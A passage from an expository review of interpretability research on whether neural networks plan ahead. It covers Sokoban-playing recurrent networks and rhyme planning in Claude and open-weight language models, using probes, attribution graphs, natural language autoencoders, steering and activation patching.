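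In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. They withheld the original results, which they had divided into 11 findings, and turned off web access. On average, the agents rediscovered 8.33 of the 11. They did best on the probe findings and less well on the interventions, and they did not find that plans grow from both ends. The underlying models may have seen the original paper in training, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings. Chung is also an author of the original study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

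### Fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested it on difficult standard levels. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say that a network "causally represents" its plan if a simple probe can extract the plan and changing the representation changes the network's actions to match.

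Their probe for box movements detected at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. To test for causation, they changed the activations at a box's square to make the probe predict a different push. The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures occurred when that push would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. When an intervention imposed a suboptimal plan, the network also often formed a better one as soon as the intervention stopped.

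The same test on the agent's own movements succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with a choice of directions. The table shows high success rates for the agent's route, but those tests used simpler levels and changed several squares at once. The agent's planned path may also have little effect while the agent is pushing a box, because the plan for the box then determines where the agent goes.

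Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step costs it some reward. They collected 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. The network's plans were worse than usual when a cycle began and then improved faster than at similar times outside cycles. The researchers suspected that the agent was pacing to give the network more time to compute, and three experiments support this:

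- Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually continued along the same path for at least 30 steps.
- They trained new networks that could also stand still at a lower cost than moving. As standing still became cheaper, the agent did it more often, while the total number of steps it spent pacing or standing still stayed roughly constant.

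Extra computation matters because an early mistake can make a level unsolvable. The network could solve some levels only with six thinking steps. Without them, it pushed its first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too soon.

The planning procedure works on boards larger than those the network was trained on, but only up to a limit. The trained network's final stage accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, so the researchers replaced it with probes that read the next move from the last layer. They did not retrain the layers themselves. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, some of them three to four times the usual area. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded up to 15 squares a side and failed on anything larger, however long it ran.

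The researchers found no procedure that generates several plans, scores each one and picks the best. They could not find a representation of how good a plan was, and they reported "low confidence" that the network does not search this way. At that point, they knew that the network had a plan and used it, but not how it made the plan.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the weights of the same network. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, the path channels, hold parts of the plan. Most of the simpler ones stand for one direction of movement by a box or the agent. In the small level, a channel for pushing boxes down would be active at b4 and b3, and one for pushing boxes right would be active at b2 and c2. Researchers can read the plan from these channels without a probe.

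Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over.

To test the path channels, the researchers erased the information these channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. So the network relies on a plan that it carries from one move to the next, which the chess network cannot do. Changing the path channels redirected boxes in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probes.

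The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting.** The first kernels respond to the picture of the board. They activate path channels around the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen each route by one square at a time. In a channel for pushing right, one pattern of weights copies activity to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box. The reverse pattern copies it to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions, so a route tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on.
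3. **Retreating.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels pass these back along the route and cancel it, which allows another route to grow.
4. **Choosing.** If short-term channels for two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other. The stronger one survives. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

### The small level worked by hand

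The small level shows how these stages produce a choice. The numbers below are invented, and the rules are much simpler than the network's: they leave out side branches and treat turns like straight moves. Each planned push starts with a value of 1, and each route grows by one push per round. When two routes join, a signal of +1 spreads from that point along both routes by one push per round. When a route hits a wall, a signal of −1 travels back along it at the same speed.

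| Round | Route that starts right | Route that starts down | Route back from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | right from b4: 1 | down from b4: 1 | right from c2: 1 |
| 1 | right from c4: 1 | down from b3: 1 | right from b2: 1 |
| 2 | every push onward from d4 hits a wall: −1 | down from b3 rises to 2 | right from b2 rises to 2 |
| 3 | right from c4 falls to 0 | down from b4 rises to 2 | right from c2 rises to 2 |
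| 4 | right from b4 falls to 0 | down from b4 stays at 2 | no change |

At the start, the two first pushes are tied. After one round, the route through b3 has joined the route back from the target, because a push down from b3 would land the box on b2, where the route back begins. The other route reaches d4 and cannot continue. By round 4, "down" has a value of 2 at the box's square and "right" has 0. If the value of each direction is then subtracted from the other, "down" stays at 2 and "right" falls to −2, so the box goes down.

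The network still has to turn this into a move for the agent, which must stand on b5 to push the box down. Other path channels copy the box's route, shifted to where the agent has to stand, and extend a path from the agent to that point. Another set of channels picks out the next step, which here would be a move right from a5 to b5.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two stages by interfering with them. On a large level where the correct route requires backing out of a dead end, they made the negative values at the wall positive. The network no longer backed out, and its plan ran through the wall. They made the same change in 512 other levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value. The change prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative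 values also have other functions.

In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppresses the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels through which the channels for "down" and "right" affect each other, both routes remained active. The network can therefore hold competing routes at least briefly, although the 2024 study had found no evidence that it holds several plans at once.

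The network does not seem to add up the steps in each route. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one seven, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter. In both cases, the network chose whichever route first made a strong connection to the target. In normal play, this usually favours short routes, because the network extends every route at about the same speed. Training penalised every step, but the network apparently learned to take short routes without representing their length.

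The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards. Activity fades as a route gets longer, and training only required the weights to sustain routes across a small board. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 squares a side instead of 15. Larger multiples made it unreliable. The researchers could predict which weights to change and roughly what would happen, which is good evidence that the account is right.

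Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions. The result is therefore not peculiar to one training run, although all five networks share the same design.

### What is still unexplained

This evidence largely answers the objection that the network has memorised solutions. The same kernels extend routes everywhere on the board, and they work with extra boxes, new walls and larger grids. Memorisation would not explain why a route grows one square at a time, or why reversing a value at a wall makes the route continue through it.

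The account is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch between boxes, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan the network chooses, even when the move doesn't affect which plan is better. The retreat from walls does not fully explain the more sophisticated revisions, such as dropping a route because it would shut the agent out of a corridor.

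It is also unclear how much the network evaluates possible routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is, because targets raise the channels' activity and obstacles lower it. They therefore describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. This description fits if competition between routes is enough for planning, but fits less well if a planner has to predict and compare the outcomes of each complete route.

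### How much this says about language models

The Sokoban results show that ordinary training can produce internal planning in a network with no built-in search. They make it more plausible that a language model could learn to plan too, but they are not evidence that any particular model does.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of early commitment in small language models, points out that the Sokoban networks were trained for planning, unlike pretrained language models. The Sokoban networks were rewarded for solving levels, not explicitly for planning, but a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. A language model learns to predict text, much of which requires little foresight.

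Bush and colleagues note that growing plans from both ends works well in Sokoban because the boxes and targets provide obvious places to start. A language model starting a line of verse has no such endpoints until it has picked a rhyme. The DRC also has a place in its memory for every square that a box might cross later. A language model has activations only for the text so far, so researchers cannot look for its plan at the position of a word it has not written.

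The DRC and standard language models also differ in how a plan persists. The DRC updates its memory at every step and can continue working on an unfinished plan. A standard language model can read its earlier activations but cannot revise them, so it has to do any further planning at later tokens. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied the probes from Bush and colleagues to new Sokoban networks that run through their layers only once per move. A four-layer network began with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well. Anokhin and colleagues also found that language models with a memory that carries over between tokens needed fewer layers than ordinary ones, but they looked for plans only in the Sokoban networks.

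Size is another obstacle to extending the Sokoban findings to language models. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, few enough that they could inspect every channel by hand. Ma and Rui studied language models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are too large for anyone to inspect this way. Most of those models encoded information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it from that position, so the close match between stored plan and action in Sokoban can't be assumed in language models.

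The methods used to study the Sokoban agent may transfer to language models better than the agent's planning algorithm does. In Sokoban, researchers could block a route and watch the plan change, or insert a later step and see the agent prepare for it. A comparable test for a language model would make its planned ending unsuitable halfway through a line, then check whether a new ending appears in its activations before the remaining words change to fit.

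## Does Claude choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

A rhyming couplet gives researchers a known place to look for a plan in a language model, because the model has to write the rest of the line before the rhyme at its end. Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku might write the second line of the carrot couplet. It could improvise, looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme first and writing the line to suit it. The researchers expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic, had set out to show that Claude did not plan ahead.

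If Claude improvised, it should compute "rabbit" just before writing the word, by combining information about sound and meaning there. If it planned, it should do an important part of that computation earlier.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to its source

The researchers looked for the source of "rabbit" with an attribution graph, a map of the steps by which a model arrives at one output for one prompt. They build the graph from the features of the replacement model. Each point is an active feature, a token of the prompt, a possible output or an error term. Each arrow has a number for how much one point adds to another:

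*A*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*s*</sub> × *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the activity of the source feature *s*, and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the strength of its connection to the receiving feature *t*. If a "rabbit" feature at the line break had an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "rabbit" at the end of the line, it would add 1.5 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, so researchers can start at the output, find the largest contributions to it, and then find what contributed to those.

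The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. *Circuit Tracing* describes a program that removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of points to a tenth, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with that sound. These in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of that line. They seem to be ordinary features for the word, much like those active when Claude reads it, rather than special features for planning.

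The method takes attention patterns as given, so the graph can show what Claude retrieved from the line break but not why it attended to it.

### Changing the words at the line break

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its explanation on Claude itself. In one set of experiments, they fixed the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving", changed features at the line break, and recorded the probability of each possible last word. In another, they had Claude write the whole line, 500 times for each change.

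| Change at the line break | Last word after "like a starving" | Last word when Claude wrote the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, several others at 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
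| Replace the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The second row is strong evidence against improvisation. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude nearly always put "habit" after "like a starving", although a starving habit makes little sense. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would more likely have named another hungry animal. When the researchers suppressed both words, Claude did something like that, but its probabilities were spread over many weak options.

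In the last row, "chimpanzee" has the new rhyme and also makes sense in the line, since a chimpanzee can starve. Its sound therefore came from the line break and its meaning from the fixed part of the line. When the researchers suppressed the original rhyme features without adding new ones, the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of its usual level, as expected from the graph.

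To test whether position mattered, researchers suppressed Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", trying one token position at a time. "Green" became a likely ending for the line only when they did this at the line break. If the injected feature simply made Claude more likely to write "green" sooner or later, it should have worked from other positions too.

However, some of the lines suggest that injecting a word also makes Claude more likely to use it before the end of the line. With "green" injected, Claude wrote lines such as "debating whether it was green or red". Suppression had a more specific effect. It made "rabbit" rare as an ending, but Claude could still use the word earlier in the line, as in "The rabbit knew he really craved it". The interventions were also unnaturally strong, since the researchers usually set suppressed features to minus ten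 times their normal activity.

### Writing towards the rhyme

To check whether the early "rabbit" features affected the rest of the line as well as its last word, the researchers drew a second graph, for the word "like". The same features were active in it, and they promoted features that usually precede comparisons such as "like a". That would explain why Claude switched to "a powerful habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

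The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" when nothing was injected. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

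Neither new ending rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme, but both lines lead up to their endings naturally. Some other lines do this less well. A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would fit. One of the successful examples shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

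The 70% figure shows that the effect is not limited to the carrot couplet. It measures how often an inserted word controls the line, though, not how often Claude plans without intervention. The only figure on unaided planning is that about half the poems had features for planned words, which may be too low if the tool missed some. The researchers also describe their case studies as selected successes, which prove that a mechanism exists but not that it is common.

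### One choice or several candidates?

At the line break, Claude had a short list of candidate endings that shaped what it wrote next, but it had not clearly chosen "rabbit". When it wrote the whole line without intervention, only 22% of its lines ended in "rabbit", and "habit" was more common. Once it had written "His hunger was like a starving", the probability of "rabbit" was 81%. Claude therefore seems to do much of the narrowing to one word during the line, as each new word suits some endings better than others.

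The list may also be incomplete. Of the lines, 34% ended in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it", and suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" only lowered that share to 30%. Claude may have improvised these endings or prepared for them with features that the researchers did not find.

Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as considering several alternatives, since both words were active at once. They doubt that this arrangement could support more complex plans, because a model can't have a feature for every possible plan. They suggest that features might combine to represent such plans, but do not know how.

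### Turning activations into English

A second Anthropic study examined the same couplet with a different tool and a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. The first model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study.

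If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstructed one, training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the squared distance between them. The researchers score the result from 0, which is no better than always guessing the average activation, to 1, a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can bring up the word "rabbit" without anyone having decided to look for it.

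At the line break after "grab it", the verbalizer's output described humorous verse, probably with a rabbit in it. The output included possible endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit" and also the word "habit". The researchers took this as a sign that Opus 4.6 planned to end the couplet with "rabbit".

The same explanation wrongly gave "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, when the first line ends in "grab it". It also quoted lines that were not in the prompt, including "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses as an example of how these explanations can be wrong. The first error matters for the claim of planning because the explanation described "rabbit" partly as a word already written and partly as one still to come.

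### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether this information affected the couplet, the researchers edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a direction for steering. They added it to the original activation at the line break:

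*h* → *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number *α* is the size of the change added to the activation, as a fraction of the activation's own size. When *α* was 0.5 or higher, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The researchers say the steering succeeded only about half the time. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In a stricter test, they replaced the activation at the line break with the one reconstructed from the edited text, but this had no effect on Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was not good enough.

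The same replacement, made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned words, consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is perhaps the most useful result for the original finding, since researchers using a different tool identified the same position in the same model as controlling the rhyme.

The evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker. Steering at the line break can change the couplet's ending, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have promoted that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and offer partial reassurance from another task. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not name any number. Edits can therefore do more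 than promote the words they contain, but this does not settle whether the couplet edit did.

We also learn less from the couplet about how Opus 4.6 prepares for a rhyme. In the main example, only the last two words changed, from "starving rabbit" to "ferocious mouse", and the second ending needs no more preparation than the first.

The couplet had also been public since March 2025, when Anthropic published it, and other papers have quoted it since. Opus 4.6's unedited line matched Haiku's word for word. If the couplet was in Opus 4.6's training data, the model may have recalled "rabbit" rather than worked out a rhyme, so an unpublished couplet would be a better test.

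### How far to trust the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many explanations against the texts behind them and found that a substantial share of the explanations' claims were false. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading explanations for themes and confirming anything important by another method. Rabbits are a theme of the couplet's explanation, so by this standard the references to them deserve more trust than a detail like the white jacket.

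These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the prompt. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme is about its internal state, so it cannot be checked against the prompt. The verbalizer may also have worked out the ending itself. It began as a copy of Claude, so it can write couplets too. Before the main training, the researchers taught it to imitate summaries in which another Claude model imagined what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. It might therefore come up with a rabbit even if the activation contained only information about carrots and the sound of "grab it". The researchers accept that it could make inferences that go beyond the activation.

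Successful reconstruction does not remove this doubt. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar system built by Chalnev. Its explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in an explanation separately. This tests only whether the claim is true of the activation, and a claim of planning must also describe what the model goes on to compute.

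Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as their autoencoders improved. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

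For these reasons, the text at the line break is best treated as a hypothesis, and the case for planning depends on the interventions. In Haiku, the interventions show that an early state controls the last word and some of the wording before it. In Opus 4.6, they show partial control over the last word and little about the wording before it.

### Repeating the experiments outside Anthropic

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not give the public access to its models' weights or activations. Both studies came from Anthropic, and several people worked on both. Even a result that depends only on Claude's answers can be hard to check. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce Opus 4.6's preference for rewarded even numbers through Anthropic's public interface.

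Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights, and Anthropic later released code and trained autoencoders for several such models. In a joint review by Anthropic and outside groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers have used the graphs to reproduce many of the original study's findings, though mostly in small models with less striking behaviour. They also found that features for rhymes often match the sound only loosely. For example, models seem to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with some for "-ent" itself. It is unclear whether the models work this way or the tool splits one rhyme into several features.

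Independent evidence about rhyme planning therefore has to come from other language models. Maar and colleagues have looked for it there with simpler methods, as have Ma and Rui.

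## Do other language models choose rhymes in advance?

Researchers have looked for planned rhymes in more than 20 language models with public weights. In nearly all of them, changing the activations at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second. Making the same change at the line break, where Claude's candidate rhyme words were active, clearly affects the rhyme in only two models. Researchers disagree about whether the models choose the words in between to lead up to the rhyme, and therefore about whether these models plan.

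### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they averaged its activations at one position over 85 lines of each kind and took the difference:

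*v* = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

They then added *v* at one token of a new first line, either the last word or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. Each model wrote 1,000 couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhyme families.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most of them then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The exceptions were two poor rhymers, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. (A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests.)

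The researchers also used their regeneration test, in which a model sees only the second line, without its last word, and has to finish it. They defined chance as the average rate at which the model produced the other rhyme families. All 23 models produced the rhyme a line had originally been written for more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least one billion parameters.

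In one couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering it towards "-ain" at the line break shifted its preference after "enduring" to "sun and rain". The words "sun and" make "rain" much more likely. Two attention heads account for most of the steering effect. In four couplets, copying the output of those two heads from the steered run into the unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the change in the model's preference. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mainly affect the model's output near the end of the second line.

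### Articles that depend on a later noun

The choice between "a" and "an" is an easier test of preparation than a rhyme, because it depends only on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Most of the answers take "a", so a model that always writes "a" does fairly well, and only the "an" cases are informative. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with model size and passed 80% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

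When a model correctly wrote "an", setting its features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. When it wrongly wrote "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect for nouns that take "a", presumably because a model writes "a" by default. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also have these features, but far fewer of them are active when the model gets the article wrong.

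The small models worked out the right number but chose the wrong verb before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they continued with "are 1 dog". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb.

The results in other languages are mixed. Chinese puts a measure word before a noun, roughly as English does in "a loaf of bread". In a test with ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the best. In Spanish, no model chose the feminine article "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and few planning features were active.

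Maar and colleagues ran a related test with pairs of answers such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering at the end of a question changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models. However, the steering vectors came from questions about elephants and questions about whales, so steering may have changed the model's representation of the question's subject. The features in the Qwen-3 study are better evidence of planning because they represent a noun that does not appear in the prompt.

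A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B is more convincing. The prompt was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer beginning "Now there". When steered towards the answer 1, the model continued with "is" 93% of the time and went on to answer 1 in 58% of cases. Steering must have affected the number as well as the verb, because the model never answered 1 when the researchers put "is" in the prompt and did not steer. However, this was their best example, and across the test questions steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time.

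### How Qwen-3 finishes a couplet

To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen had the same Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels were enough, as in "craze" and "page".

The researchers could trace how the rhyme came about in the larger models. These models begin the second line with little sign of a plan. As the line nears its end, features that track this become active and cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line. The model retrieves features for the sound there and uses them to pick a word. When the researchers boosted the end-tracking features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two words too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing these features reduced the share of couplets that rhymed in this test from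 100% to under 20%.

They then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different sound. The two larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, which meets their condition for forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than they normally vary when a model writes the same line twice.

But the new words did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. When the model, still being steered, had to supply the last word of each line, it produced the new rhyme about as often for the original line as for the steered one. The paper concludes that Qwen-3 models plan couplets forward but hardly backward.

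They found a possible exception in a small minority of couplets, where a feature for one particular word was active before the phrase leading up to it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". When they boosted such features while a model continued a children's story, the model sometimes wrote whole phrases like "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the chosen word, led up to it and made sense.

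### Does steering change a plan or a cue?

Steering the model towards "-ain" at the word "brick" might replace a plan for the end of the second line, or it might only change the model's record of the sound it has to match. In that case, even a model that never plans would end its line on the new rhyme.

Where steering works suggests that the model uses a cue rather than a plan. Steering at the last word of the first line is usually most effective in the lower layers, which mainly represent the word itself. If the model turned the cue into a plan as it wrote, the plan should also appear at later positions. But when Ma and Rui patched several positions in the opening words of the second line, in all layers at once, the rhyme never changed.

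The regeneration results for steered lines don't help determine whether steering changes a plan or only a cue. If it changes only the cue, the model should write the sort of line it always writes after an "-ain" ending, with whatever preparation that normally involves. Steered and ordinary lines would then get similar scores, as they did. The case for planning therefore depends mostly on the ordinary lines, for which regeneration produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

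Those lines may reflect preparation for the rhyme, or they may simply stay on one subject. Many words ending in "-ight" relate to light and darkness. If a first line about dusk ends in "night", the second line is likely to mention stars or lamps. A model given only "The lamps along the harbour gave their" may well add "light" even with no rhyme to match. The chance level doesn't correct for this, because it comes from rhyme families that may suit other subjects. Steering partly corrects for it by changing the target rhyme while keeping the first line's subject. But a steering vector averaged over words like "night", "light" and "bright" could encode some of their meaning as well as their sound.

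Hanna and Ameisen control better for subject matter. They compare two second lines written for the same first line, and they steer with features for sounds, such as a vowel or a final consonant, rather than features for single words. With these controls, the sign of preparation for the rhyme disappears.

Continued steering could have hidden a small effect, but even the best models reached the new rhyme only about 40% of the time, so the rate had plenty of room to rise. Suppose the words of a steered line raised the chance of the new rhyme from 5% to 10% in a regeneration test, roughly doubling the odds. Doubling the odds from a starting rate of 40% would give nearly 60%, a difference that should have been easy to see. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the effects of steering and wording are independent.

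The test has other weaknesses. The rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and boosting the ones it found to seven times their normal activity could have disturbed the wording without steering it toward the new rhyme. In the larger models, however, steered lines led to the new rhyme slightly more often.

Without steering, the models finished their original lines with the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time, but finished the steered lines with it only about 60% of the time. This gap could be evidence of planning, since the original wording may have been better preparation for the original rhyme. But the first figure was bound to be close to 100%, because the researchers had used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully.

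These results are consistent with each other if the models prepare for the rhyme only a little, and mostly in the last few words. The heads in Gemma 2 9B and the end-tracking features in Qwen-3 both act mainly late in the line. Phrases like "sun and rain" and "in the night" need only a word or two of preparation. Shared subject matter could explain the rest of the regeneration result.

Steering at the last word is therefore probably best described as changing a cue. The cue seems to influence the rhyme and some of the words just before it, but there is little evidence that it shapes the whole line.

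Ma and Rui used prompts that would allow a better test. Their paired first lines differ only in the last word, and the two last words have similar meanings: "fright" and "fear", "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain". Suppose a model wrote many second lines for each prompt and then had to supply the last word of each without seeing the first line. If lines written after "fear" led to words like "appear", and lines written after "fright" led to words like "night", the difference would be hard to explain by subject matter.

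### Does the rhyme move to the line break?

If changing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, the model must at least have moved information about the rhyme there from an earlier word.

Ma and Rui tested whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families choose rhymes in advance. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word and tested them on another 200. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. They did much better in couplets, where the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break.

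To see whether the information was concentrated at the line break, the researchers compared probes there with probes at the first word of the second line. The largest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest models had a gap clearly above zero.

Activation patching gave much more uneven results. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break switched the output to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases, with the peak at layer 33. This test used five pairs of prompts and 20 samples from each, and the rate for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The last word controlled the rhyme in earlier layers, but its influence fell sharply around layer 30 as the influence of the line break rose. None of the other models showed this shift. The table gives the percentage of lines that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers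 patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The choice of tool does not explain this pattern. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering vectors on the largest model of each family. Steering at the line break changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-27B and had almost no effect in the other two models. Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and also in Gemma-2-9B, a model the patching study did not include, so Gemma-3-27B is not unique.

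In these two models, the last word of the first line still matters. When Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to either that word or the line break after it, the model could still rhyme and lead up to the rhyme fairly well. When they blocked both, it mostly failed. In Gemma 2 9B, they found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at line breaks.

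### A sound or a word?

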